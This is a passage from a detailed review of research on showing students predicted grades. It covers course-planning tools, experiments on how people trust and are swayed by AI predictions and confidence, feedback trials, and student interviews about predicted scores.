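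| Grades open | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Opening the grades panel lowered averages by 0.08 when the hours panel was open, but made almost no difference when it was folded. Perhaps knowing the hours helps students plan their work, but students who also see reassuring grades decide they don't need to put in those hours. The evidence that the two panels interact is uncertain. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.003, but its table marks the same result as significant only at the 10% level, which fits the estimate and standard error better.

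### Did students put in less effort?

In the first experiment at Stanford, none of eight measures of course choice changed significantly, including past grades, reported hours and the number of departments. Chaturapruek and colleagues conclude that students took much the same courses but did slightly worse in them. They note that at Cornell University, by contrast, students moved towards leniently graded courses after the university began publishing median grades in 1998, especially weaker students.

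Mitchell Stevens, a member of the team, suggests in the Stanford University article that students arrive unsure how hard their courses will be, and that when they see that a high proportion of earlier students got As, they "may invest a little less effort". The larger estimate for newer students fits this explanation, as does the second experiment's finding that grades matter more than hours. A high predicted score might cause the same complacency.

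But the researchers did not measure effort, and their direct evidence that performance fell within courses is modest. Encouraged first-years did worse than other first-years in 24 of their 40 most popular courses, but a count at least that high would occur about 13% of the time if each course were a coin toss. Among second-years the count was 27 of 40, which is more convincing, though many of the same students appear in several courses. The team also points out that lower grades may be worth accepting in exchange for less stress at a high-pressure university. A student who studies less to make time for a research project or sleep might not regret a slightly lower average.

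The result might not apply to personal predictions. At a university where most people get high marks, the grade distribution reassures everyone, including students who are likely to do worse. Suppose 60% of past students got an A in a course, but only 20% of those with weak records did. Carta shows a student with a weak record the 60%, whereas a good predictive model would show the 20%. If false reassurance caused the drop in grades, personal predictions might prevent it for weak students while reassuring strong ones even more. At a university where many students fail, seeing past grades could alarm students instead.

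### Personal predictions for choosing courses

ESPOL, a technical university in Ecuador, has a tool called iCoRA that predicts individual grades. Students use it to plan the coming term before they meet their adviser, and ESPOL's *ICora* recommends it for counsellors as well. A student drags courses into a panel, and the tool shows the likely range of grades for each course and for the student's overall average. The predictions depend partly on the combination of courses, so adding a hard course can change the predictions for the others. A "Why?" button lists the factors behind each prediction.

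Méndez, Galárraga and Chiluiza (2021), in *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning*, tested the tool in two studies with computer science students. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not want to influence students' attitudes to real courses, so they had participants plan a term for a fictional student and wrote their own formulas to generate the grade predictions.

Before using iCoRA, the twelve students in the first study said they usually chose courses by aiming for a certain workload, balancing hard courses with easier ones, or following the order of the programme. Afterwards, all twelve named the predicted grades as the most important reason for their choice. On average, the top of the predicted range for the overall grade was better for the combination of courses a student chose than for 96% of the combinations that student had tried. Recordings showed that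 students often disregarded workload and difficulty.

This looks like over-reliance on the predictions, but the task encouraged it. The students were planning for an imaginary student, so they wouldn't have to do the work themselves, and a high predicted grade on the screen was an obvious target. The study also had no comparison group planning a term without predictions. When planning a real term, the same students might have thought more about their free time.

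The second study was larger and included such a comparison. Its analysis covered 79 students, each of whom planned five terms. They saw no predictions for the first term. For the other four, 42 students saw fairly specific displays: an exact value marked on a scale, a range, a bar, or a row of stars. The other 37 saw vaguer ones: circles of different sizes, colours, short written messages, or simple faces that smiled more broadly for better grades. Nobody saw a predicted overall average this time.

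The tendency to pick the best-looking combination largely disappeared. The chosen combination's highest predicted grade ranked at about the 59th percentile of those the student had tried, compared with the 87th in the first study. Without predictions, it ranked at the 66th. Méndez and colleagues suspect that the predicted overall average caused the behaviour in the first study, since it matters more to students' careers than any single grade, but they acknowledge that this is a guess. The two studies also differed in their participants, their explanations and whether a researcher was watching, so a proper test would hide the overall average from a random half of students in the same study.

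The percentile compares a choice only with other combinations the same student considered, so it can miss a general shift towards courses with better predictions. Such a shift occurred in the group with specific displays.

| Display | Average predicted grade of chosen courses (out of 10) | Average weekly workload per course (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 7.33 | 4.34 |
| Exact value | 7.72 | 3.84 |
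| Range | 7.63 | 3.93 |
| Bars | 7.62 | 4.02 |
| Stars | 7.61 | 3.97 |

All four displays led students to choose courses with higher predicted grades. Workloads also fell, but the change was statistically significant only for the exact value and the stars. The students were therefore not accepting heavier workloads to get higher grades, as the first study had suggested. They may have wanted lighter courses, or the courses they chose for their predicted grades may have happened to be lighter.

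Practice could also explain part of the change, because the term without predictions always came first. The later terms offered the same courses under new names, so students may have become better at the task. The group with vague displays had as much practice and showed no significant change, which counts against this explanation. But the researchers did not test whether the change differed between the two groups, and the group with vague displays was slightly smaller, so a real change there could have failed to reach significance.

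Changing the visual form did not clearly improve students' decisions. Results did not differ significantly among the four specific displays. Students who saw written messages chose more courses than those who saw bars (about 5.2 compared with 4.4), and students who saw messages or faces opened the explanations more often than those who saw exact values or bars. These are five significant results from 80 comparisons between groups, and chance alone would be expected to produce about four.

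Among students shown specific displays, 76% thought the range was the most suitable, often because an exact grade seemed hard to believe. Yet their course choices did not differ noticeably between the range and the exact value. In the other group, 74% preferred the written messages, and some said these sounded like advice from a friend or an adviser. A familiar tone may increase students' trust without making the prediction more accurate.

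Few students looked closely at the reasons for a prediction. In the first study, those who opened an explanation a second time spent an average of 12 seconds on it, down from 53 the first time. The researchers shortened the explanations for the second study, but students opened none in 49% of the planning tasks. Méndez and colleagues suggest this may be automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. Or the students may have seen little point in checking predictions about a fictional student. Because that student never took the courses, there were no real grades to show how much trust the predictions deserved.

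## Experiments on belief in machine predictions and on self-assessment

Some laboratory experiments can detect over-trust without real grades by using predictions the researchers made up. These predictions contain no information about the person who receives them, so anyone who relies on one is over-trusting it.

### Do people believe predictions about themselves?

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave people a choice based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both box A and box B, or only box B. Before choosing, they learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants did not see the prediction, and their choice could not change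 what was in box B.

Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking box B alone. But a person who thinks the AI can predict their choice may take only box B, expecting the AI to have foreseen this and filled it. The "AI" did not actually use a predictive model.

In the first study, 41% of the people who heard about an AI prediction gave up the dollar, compared with 26% of those who heard that a random wheel had decided what was in box B. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar with the AI and 15.3% with a random device. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference.

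Naito and Shirado estimate that giving up the dollar reduced participants' earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted, compared with always taking both boxes. But across the two studies, about 18% gave up the dollar even when the device was random, perhaps because they misunderstood the task. The AI raised this share to about 43%, so it cost the average participant about 25 cents.

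People in the second study thought the AI was right about 62% of the time, which isn't enough to justify giving up the dollar. If a person treats their own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted, and believes the AI is right with probability *q*, they can expect 3*q* dollars from box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) from both boxes. Box B alone is better only if *q* is above two thirds. At 62%, it is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14. Those who gave up the dollar also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others did. Naito and Shirado suggest that they felt a need to act as they had expected themselves to. Some may have been gambling on the $3, since people who liked taking risks were more likely to choose box B alone.

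Human predictions also have this effect. In a third study, 303 people read imaginary scenarios with the same structure, such as a job interview. They made the choice equivalent to giving up the dollar in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. A teacher's forecast might therefore influence a student more than one from a dashboard.

The fourth study tested whether people stop believing an AI that keeps getting them wrong. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For some of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. In this group, 30.6% still took only box B in the last round, twice the 15.3% in the second study's random groups. Naito and Shirado say the effect survived five failed predictions in a row, but the AI failed only when a participant took box B alone, and nobody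 could have seen more than four failures before making their last choice. The comparison is also between this group's fifth choice and the only choice made by the second study's groups. The 30.6% is close to the 26% in the first study's random group.

Over the five rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. People who kept finding box B empty started taking both boxes, which made the AI right about them. Participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58%, though an outsider might have concluded that the AI was improving. The predictions were self-fulfilling because they determined whether box B held money. A predicted exam score doesn't affect the exam result in this way unless the university also uses it to decide who gets tutoring.

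A student can't choose an exam mark the way these participants chose a box, and usually has past marks to compare with the prediction. But the experiments show that some people give weight to a machine's prediction about them without evidence that it is accurate.

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, asked people directly whether they believed such predictions. After a simulated investment game, 238 participants read forecasts of their future investing that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or personality psychology. The researchers had written the forecasts in advance and randomly assigned participants to read either that they were rational investors heading for higher returns or that they were impulsive investors heading for lower returns. On a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated validity rating for forecasts attributed to AI was 5.1 when they were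 flattering and about 3.9, just below the midpoint, when they were unflattering. The paper concludes that people generally find fictitious AI predictions convincing, but these ratings show that this is mainly true of flattering ones.

People who believed the astrological forecasts also tended to believe the AI's, and the researchers found no evidence that analytical thinkers were more sceptical. But the participants were rating short texts about a game, and agreeing with one had no consequences for them. A student deciding whether to drop a course has more reason to question a prediction.

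Experience with AI can reduce exaggerated beliefs about its benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group thought that AI would raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. The actual effect was 3.9 points, and students in the group with access to AI, most of whom had used it, estimated 3.0. Describing an AI system negatively may be less effective. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will* (2023), people expected to score about 142 points with a sham AI switched on and 130 with it off, even when the researchers had described the system negatively. Both experiments concern help from AI, which people can try repeatedly. Students see only one exam result for each course, so they need much longer to learn how far to trust a predicted score.

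### Do people act on false scores?

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) gave participants seriously inaccurate algorithmic scores that predicted how they would behave. The participants shifted their behaviour towards the scores, even though they had an incentive to act on their real preferences.

Bauer and Gill think anchoring is one reason. Besides staying close to the displayed number, people may search their memory for evidence that fits it. A student who sees a low predicted score might think of the lectures they missed. Their other reason is that a score can provide an excuse. If a manager hires someone despite a prediction of poor performance, the new employee may conclude that the manager doesn't expect much.

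Participants in this experiment could change their behaviour as soon as they saw the score. An exam result also depends on what a student knows, so a false prediction would have to change how the student works before it could affect the result. The excuse could still matter if the student knows that a teacher has seen a low prediction.

### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

A machine can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 Americans guessed from facts such as age and occupation whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone, stating each time how sure they were of their own answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants' own answers were right about 64% of the time.

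While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to the AI's 80.4%, and it remained closer than at the start after they stopped using the AI. Their accuracy didn't change. Of the 270 participants, 201 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their self-assessment worse. For example, if someone who is right 64% of the time becomes 78% sure instead of 74%, their overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 14. At the start, more accurate participants were also slightly more confident, but this link disappeared once they began working with the AI.

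The shift was smaller when participants learned after each question whether they had been right. In that group, confidence on the final 40 questions was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Students rarely get feedback this often between receiving a predicted score and taking the exam.

Nobody in the experiment answered all 120 questions without the AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most confident participants became less sure, which practice alone wouldn't explain. But unusually high ratings also tend to fall when researchers measure them again. A better test would show different people different levels of AI confidence.

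*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised first with the correct answers and then with an AI, before taking a test alone. The AI was about 94% accurate for every group, but the researchers displayed its output in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only whether the AI classified each cell as a blast.

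Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies shrank from roughly 25 percentage points to 20, while the other groups barely changed. In the cautious group, the share of estimates that were at most 10% or at least 90% fell from almost half before people saw the AI to under 40% afterwards. All three groups became about three points more accurate at classifying cells, so people who saw the cautious probabilities seem mainly to have learned to be less sure in general, rather than to recognise which cells were difficult.

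The two experiments support each other, because a confident AI made most people more confident and a cautious one made them less so. A predicted score of 82 with no range might therefore make a student more certain about their result, and a predicted range of 70 to 90 might make them less certain. But neither experiment gave participants a forecast of their own results. In both, people judged many similar cases and saw the AI's confidence dozens of times.

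It would also be a mistake to exaggerate the uncertainty of a predicted score to make students more cautious. Students need accurate figures, and strong students, who already tend to underestimate their own scores slightly, might become even less confident.

### False marks and students' expectations

Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, falsified a mark for finished work. They gave 154 future mathematics teachers six questions on Pythagoras' theorem and then told them how many they had answered correctly. The reported number could be up to three too high or too low. The participants then answered six more questions, rating their confidence in the answer after each one.

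Participants who received a better mark than they deserved had higher self-efficacy before the second set of questions, and those who received a worse one had lower self-efficacy. But the false marks had no detectable effect on how well participants' confidence in the answers they had just given matched their results, or on how overconfident they were.

A predicted score could still distort self-assessment. Ernst and colleagues measured self-efficacy before the second set by asking participants how confident they were that they could solve one question out of six, two out of six, and so on, which is close to asking them to forecast their score. The false marks therefore changed what people expected to achieve, but not how they judged answers they had already given, perhaps because the question itself provided better evidence. A student who sees a predicted score weeks before an exam has no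 questions to go by, so the forecast is the more relevant measure.

In a follow-up study, 26 participants thought aloud. Those with inflated marks judged their answers more by cues such as how familiar a question looked, and less by what they knew. Each group had eight or nine people, so this is only a hint of how inflated marks might harm self-assessment.

### Telling students how wrong they were

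A course can also show students how far off their own forecasts were. *Changes in metacognitive monitoring accuracy in an introductory physics course* (Morphew, 2020) studied 284 students at an American university who forecast their score just before each of four exams. After every exam, a randomly chosen half received an email with their forecast, their actual score and a note on whether they had guessed too high or too low. The others saw only their scores.

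The table shows students' average overconfidence (forecast minus score) in points out of 100. The first exam took place before any emails went out.

| Students, by average exam score | First exam: no emails | First exam: emails | Final exam: no emails | Final exam: emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 21.7 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 25.8 |
| Second quarter | 12.8 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Third quarter | 9.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
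| Top quarter | 3.1 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

On the final exam, students in the bottom quarter who received emails were 8 points more overconfident than those who did not. The gap was already 2.4 points on the first exam, so it grew by about 5.6 points. In the second-lowest quarter, it grew by 5.3 points. The emails seem to have had little effect on overconfidence in the stronger half.

This is surprising, because the emails told students exactly how wrong they had been. Morphew cites research in which students' forecasts followed the grade they wanted more closely than the grade they got. An email about the last exam might not change the grade a student hopes for on the next one.

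The finding is uncertain, however. The emails had no significant effect on the second or third exam, and the evidence that they affected weak and strong students differently on the final is borderline (p = 0.08). Overconfidence can also grow when scores fall, even if forecasts don't rise. In an earlier classroom study that Morphew cites, similar feedback made weaker students' forecasts more accurate but did not improve their exam results.

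Telling people that they are overconfident may not be enough in the laboratory either. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 159 people answer 20 questions like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, then told them whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Those who answered another 20 questions without an AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Those who had an AI's help did improve, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing with the AI too much. Someone who copies a good adviser's answers and confidence will look well calibrated without having become better at judging their own work.

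### Feedback that helped some students

Other kinds of feedback have helped students who misjudged themselves. In *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), 459 upper-secondary pupils wrote an essay in English as a foreign language, revised it and assessed their own work on each version. A randomly chosen group received comments from a language model, GPT-3.5, to use in the revision. On average, the comments had no significant effect on self-assessment accuracy. Among pupils whose first self-assessments were inaccurate, those who received comments improved in accuracy more than those who did not. Pupils whose first self-assessments were accurate became less accurate with the comments.

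The improvement is more convincing than the decline because it rests on a comparison with similar pupils in the control group. The decline comes from exploratory analysis, and some pupils who judged themselves accurately the first time were just lucky, so they would tend to be less accurate the second time anyway. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if outside information mainly helps people whose own judgement is poor.

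*Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration* (Lee, Stinar and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used AI to train college students to predict their own learning, whereas a dashboard makes the prediction for them. Among 133 students, learning gains were 8.9% higher with the training than without it, which the researchers attribute to changes in how the students studied. Calibration among overconfident students improved by 4.1% more than in the control group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The trial is small, but it suggests that students might benefit from making their own prediction before they see the machine's.

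A Spanish trial measured exam results as well as students' prior expectations. In *Does Relative Performance Feedback Improve Academic Outcomes*, Macías Domínguez, Santero Sánchez and colleagues (2026) told a random half of 386 university students their class rank on a midterm exam along with their marks. The other half received only their marks. Final exam scores were 0.41 points out of 10 higher among those who learned their rank, after adjustment for midterm marks and background. But with adjustment only for midterm marks and degree programme, the difference was 0.17 points and not significant. The result calls for some caution because it depends so much on the adjustments.

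The effect of learning their rank depended on what grade students had expected at the start of the course. Those who had expected a higher grade than their midterm mark gained 0.67 points. Those who had predicted accurately showed no clear effect. Those who had expected a lower grade lost an estimated 0.43 points, although the evidence for this loss is much weaker. The pattern fits students being alarmed by bad news and complacent after good news. Students might respond less to a predicted score than to their actual rank on a completed exam, because a prediction may be wrong and they can tell themselves that the model is mistaken.

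### When overconfident people ignore the machine

Students who overestimate themselves may be the most likely to ignore a prediction that could correct them. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions to answer, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four questions out of six. When they disagreed with the AI, participants who overestimated their own score switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those who judged their score correctly. The overestimators ended up with 45% of their answers right, compared with 61% for those who had judged themselves correctly.

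He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on AI, but under-reliance could also cause people to be counted as overestimators. The study counted people as overestimating themselves if they guessed a higher score than their final one, which they got after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose two people both guess that they got four questions right. One followed the AI's good advice and did get four. The other rejected it, got only three as a result, and so counts as an overestimator, even though both were equally confident.

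The researchers also tried a short tutorial with correct answers and explanations. Among people who had misjudged their score, the average error in estimating it fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But among those who had underestimated themselves, the share of correct answers then fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suspect that the tutorial made these people feel superior to the AI. However, people who score higher than they expected have often had some luck, so their results would probably have fallen even without a tutorial. Overall, people who had the tutorial did not differ significantly in performance or reliance from those who didn't.

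Experiments that randomly assigned good and bad news give firmer evidence that people discount what they don't want to hear. Ernst and colleagues' participants were more willing to accept marks that were too high than marks that were too low. Lee and colleagues found the same preference for flattering forecasts in the investment experiment. Weak students may therefore under-trust an accurate prediction simply because it is usually bad news for them, and strong students may over-trust an inflated one because it is good news. But the over-optimistic students in Madrid seem to have taken their disappointing ranks seriously, so people don't always dismiss bad news.

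### Randomising the predicted score itself

No published experiment appears to have shown real students randomly varied predictions of their own exam scores. The American and Dutch trials randomised whether students saw a prediction. Riiid randomised which model produced the prediction, but did not report what scores users saw. Ernst and colleagues falsified marks for finished work, and Bauer and Gill's false scores concerned behaviour outside education. Nobody therefore knows how much raising the displayed prediction by, say, five points would change a student's own forecast, effort or exam result.

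Researchers could run this experiment without lying to students about their prospects. If two equally accurate models predict 58 and 64 for the same student, a university could choose at random which prediction to show and tell students that it is comparing two models. Students would forecast their own score before and after seeing the prediction, and the university would later compare exam results.

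Suppose students shown a predicted score of 64 raise their own forecasts by three points more than students shown 58. That is half the six-point difference between the two models' predictions. If they also score 1.2 points higher on the exam, each extra predicted point has added 0.2 points to the result, which is *c* in the earlier worked example.

The effect on forecasts would be fairly easy to detect, but the effect on exam results would not. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 1.2 points is 0.08 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the trial would need about 2,500 students in each group, even if the two models' predictions always differed by six points. Two good models' predictions would differ by less for many students, so the trial would have to be even larger.

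## What students say after seeing their predicted results

Several research teams have asked students what they thought when they saw their predicted results, mostly at two British universities, Ulster University and the Open University, which teaches at a distance. Trials rarely record these reactions, though they can measure how showing a prediction changes marks or motivation on average.

### Green, orange and red scores

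For *Predictive Learning Analytics and the Creation of Emotionally Adaptive Learning Environments* (2021), Joseph-Richard, Uhomoibhi and Jaffrey invited 42 business students at Ulster to look at a dashboard that only staff had used until then. It showed each student's estimated chance of scoring at least 50% in a course, coloured green, amber or red.

Students said aloud what they felt as they looked at their predicted results. They had a card that defined eight emotions: anger, boredom, confusion, contempt, curiosity, disgust, frustration and "eureka". They could also name others. The researchers stayed silent until afterwards, when they discussed the answers with each student. The card suited the task poorly, because students never used five of the eight words and had to supply comfort, fear and scepticism themselves.

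Joseph-Richard and colleagues write in their abstract that they showed predictions to all 42 students, but the published percentages imply that only the 22 undergraduates and one of the 20 postgraduates chose to look.

| Group | Students | What they saw | What they said they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious and motivated | 12 | Green scores | Work harder, or keep up their effort |
| Comforted and sceptical | 6 | Confirmation that they would pass | Change nothing |
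| Confused and fearful | 4 | Orange scores, in at least some cases | Unclear; they worried about seeing red |
| Not interested | 20 | Nothing, with one exception | Not asked |

The groups overlap, since two students are each quoted in two of them. Harris, for example, was eager to see his prediction, but he also asked why he should change anything when the computer couldn't know that his family had been visiting.

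More than half of the undergraduates said a good prediction would make them work harder. One of them, Mary, "automatically trusted the system", which had shown her what she expected. Another, Dionne, said she would question the system's accuracy if it gave her a low score. Without knowing how often the predictions were right, both students judged the system by whether it matched their expectations.

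The reactions to bad predictions were mostly hypothetical. "If my score is in RED, I will feel very very sick," said Susanna, and George thought a low score would have left him deflated for a good while. Joseph-Richard and colleagues write that students experienced such feelings when they saw unexpected scores, but the students they quote were describing what they would feel. The team had also invited 40 students the system classed as at risk, but none came.

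Some of the fear came from a misunderstanding that the display encouraged. Alex imagined that a red score would mean "you're going to fail", but the dashboard's target was a mark of 50%, and the pass mark was 40%. In earlier years, about 3% of students had scored 40% or less and 14.7% had scored 50% or less, so roughly four in five of those who missed the target still passed. The researchers make the same mistake when they describe a student with a score of 27% as having a 27% chance of passing.

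### What students intend and what they do

Joseph-Richard and colleagues did not check whether the motivated students went on to study more. One of the researchers was also teaching these students at the time, so the students had a reason to sound enthusiastic.

Records of behaviour are scarcer, and those available concern current grades rather than predictions. Campus Technology's *Students More Likely to Read Alerts that Deliver Good News* (2017) reports that students opened 42% of the alerts telling them their grade was among the highest, but only 24% of those telling them it had dropped. Students may avoid bad news, or those with high grades may open more messages of every kind. Bad news doesn't always put students off, since they opened alerts that placed them in the bottom 5% of the class more often than alerts about a rising or falling grade. Open rates also don't show whether students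 studied after reading an alert.

Students who feel bad don't necessarily give up. Lim, Dawson and colleagues (2021), in *Students' perceptions of, and emotional responses to, personalised learning analytics-based feedback*, held focus groups in four courses where teachers used data on students' learning to send personal feedback, not predictions. Students often had negative emotions about the feedback but said it made them want to put in more effort, though this is only what they reported. They also felt that the feedback showed their teachers cared, and a predicted score on a dashboard may not give that impression.

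### Would kinder wording help?

Theo, one of the Ulster students, wanted universities to present the data "more tactfully". An experiment suggests that more tactful wording may make little difference. Howell, Roberts and Mancini (2018), in *Learning analytics messages*, showed 320 undergraduates three imaginary alerts, for a High Distinction, a Pass and a Fail. They randomly varied each alert's sender, its style, and whether it compared the student with classmates.

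The predicted grade had large effects. Students felt better after seeing the High Distinction than after the other two grades, but they reported lower academic resilience, which is roughly the ability to keep going after a setback. This could be complacency, or students who have just read about a top grade may find it hard to imagine struggling. The sender, the style and the comparison had no detectable effect on feelings or resilience.

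Better wording may still have a small benefit. If each feature had two versions, about 160 students saw each one, and a comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Each student also saw all three grades, which made the grade easier to notice than the style. An imaginary Fail also has no consequences for the student, and someone with a real one might care much more about how the message is worded.

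Still, if the grade itself causes most of the distress, a designer can't remove that distress by rewording the text around the grade. Valle and colleagues added prompts to their predictive dashboard that seemed to make students more anxious, which is consistent with this explanation. Changing the information may affect students more than changing the tone. *Emotional and motivational effects of automated and personalized formative feedback* studied feedback on group work, not predictions. It found that comparing learners with one another harmed their motivation, while comparing them with a fixed standard made those who fell short feel worse and those who exceeded it feel better.

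Students may like gentle wording even if it doesn't change how they feel. Herodotou, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *A Participatory Approach to Designing a Student-Facing Dashboard*, showed Open University students a prediction for an imaginary struggling student as rainy weather, with the message "It's OK! We all get caught in the rain sometimes". One student found this more understanding than being told "you're in trouble". Others liked a growing tree because it seemed less judgmental than a frowning face. But one pointed out that some people like rain, and some thought such pictures could mislead and wanted actual scores.

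### Advice as well as a forecast

The same 20 students, all taking online business courses, discussed which information they would find useful. Herodotou and colleagues counted 17 opinions on each item, including these.

| Item | Useful | Less useful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended material for the next assignment | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| A way to contact the tutor | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Scores on marked assignments | 8 | 1 | 8 |
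| Comparison with other students | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Forecast for the next assignment | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Students who liked the forecast said a poor one would push them to revise. Those who disliked it objected that it couldn't foresee events in their lives. One student had done well despite being in hospital and felt this deserved recognition. More students rated the forecast as less useful than rated it as useful, but the team kept it in the design as "a key component". The team left out the number of failed credits because that was negative information, yet a forecast can be just as negative. With so few students, we can't tell which choice was right, but their responses don't show that students demanded a prediction.

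In earlier interviews at the same university, students also said they wanted advice. Rets, Herodotou and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard*, showed 21 students their predicted assignment grades, their activity on the course website and suggestions for what to study next. Most welcomed the suggestions, and one asked for "advice on how to get better", "rather than just numbers". The software based its suggestions partly on what earlier students with scores above 75% had read. Those students may have done well for other reasons, so the fact that most students welcomed the suggestions doesn't show that following them would raise anyone's marks.

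Some of these students were relieved to find that they were doing better than they had thought. But one woman, who finished the course with 88 points, felt "a little bit undersold" when she saw that the system had once predicted a lower grade than she got. She took it as a sign that the university didn't believe in her. Students who later earned distinctions tended to say that they learned nothing new from the dashboard, while those with lower passes more often said that it would help them adjust their studying. This fits the idea that predictions are most informative for students who are poor at judging their own performance, though the sample included only one student who failed.

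Several students distrusted the click counts behind the predictions because they studied from books or printouts. In *Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2020) examined 3,054 cases in which the university's model was confident that a student would not submit the first assignment. In 383 of them, about one in eight, the student did submit. The team interviewed 14 of these students, and five had worked mostly offline or from outside sources. Others already knew the material or had caught up at the last minute after a delayed student loan or an illness. Students who work from printouts therefore have reason to give a click-based warning less weight, but not to ignore it, since seven in eight of these confident warnings were right. The error rate is probably higher for students who work offline, but the study did not measure it.

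Students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia asked for grade predictions. For *Aligning Learners' Expectations and Performance by Learning Analytics System*, Brdnik, Šumak and Podgorelec (2022) analysed 276 questionnaires and held focus groups with 19 students, then built a page for a first-year engineering course. Students in the focus groups mentioned grade prediction 13 times and comparison with classmates 25 times, although one student could account for several mentions. They wanted the prediction early in the semester, with the reasons behind it.

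On the page, students predicted to pass see their predicted grade and an explanation. Students predicted to fail see a comparison of how successful and unsuccessful students had used the course website, along with places to get help, but no exact grade. This comes closer to the advice that the Open University students wanted.

The focus groups expected that seeing such data would motivate average and strong students and discourage weak ones. Several students suggested deceiving those at risk to motivate them. Only ten students had tried the page when Brdnik and colleagues published, and they looked at other people's data. Asked whether the page would motivate them, they gave an average answer of 3.8 out of 5, but this is weak evidence of how they would react to a failing prediction of their own.

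### Students who would rather not know

At Ulster, 19 of the 20 postgraduates declined to look at their predictions. Some said they already knew what the dashboard would show, and others said they had no time or didn't care. The one who did look, Georgina, said afterwards that she preferred "blissful ignorance" to finding out she was doing badly. Postgraduates may be more confident or busier than undergraduates, but the researchers also met the postgraduates in large focus groups and the undergraduates alone or in pairs. Someone in a group of ten might decline to look at their score to avoid being asked about it afterwards.

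Other students object to the setting in which they see the prediction rather than the prediction itself. Isra, also at Ulster, described a student who hopes for 65 and sees a prediction of 55 on a laptop at eleven at night. In a lecturer's office, the same student could explain what had gone wrong. Students also seem comfortable with predictions that prompt a conversation. Calvert (2019), in *Usage of Early Alerts Indicators on two level 1 modules*, asked Open University statistics students how they would feel if tutors used pass probabilities to decide whom to contact. The 69 who replied had few reservations.

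Anxiety is another reason students may not want to see a prediction. In *Hiding score prediction after answering drill questions*, a thread on a test-preparation site's forum, a tutor writing as 170PlusRyan asked whether students could turn off the prediction that appeared after every question, because it seemed to make a few of them anxious. The site already had a setting for this. But hiding the prediction may not remove the anxiety. Valle recalls from interviews during the American statistics trial that students who feared doing poorly were more anxious whichever dashboard they had.

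It is hard to tell in advance who will opt out. In *To Opt in or to Opt Out* (Merikko, Ng and colleagues, 2022), 158 students on an online course could choose whether to receive feedback on their progress towards their own goals. The feedback did not include predictions. Among the 73 who answered a survey, those with lower self-efficacy were more hesitant to share data about their performance. But neither this hesitancy nor students' study habits predicted well who declined the feedback, so a university will have to ask students whether they want to see a prediction.

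### Who volunteers for interviews

Interviews can reveal reactions that a questionnaire would miss, such as students feeling that the prediction underrates them, and the reasons for those reactions. Interviews can't show how common the reactions are, partly because so few students agree to take part.

| Study | Students invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert (short questionnaire) | 910 | 69 | 7.6% |
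| Hlosta and colleagues | 527 | 27 | 5.1% |
| Rets and colleagues | 678 | 21 | 3.1% |
| Herodotou and colleagues | 791 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Joseph-Richard and colleagues, at-risk students only | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Volunteers also tend to be doing well. Of the 21 students whom Rets and colleagues interviewed, 14 (67%) earned a distinction, compared with 14% of everyone on the course. Herodotou and colleagues studied a more varied group of 20 students. Seven had withdrawn from a course before, but the group discussed an imaginary person's forecast, not their own.

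Even a random sample of 22 students could miss some reactions. If one student in ten responded to a prediction with anger, a sample that size would include no angry students about 10% of the time. If only students with red scores get angry, and none of them volunteer, interviewing more volunteers won't reveal their anger. A university could learn something about those students without recruiting them by recording who opens the prediction page, what colour they see and whether they come back.

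## How teachers and advisers use machine scores

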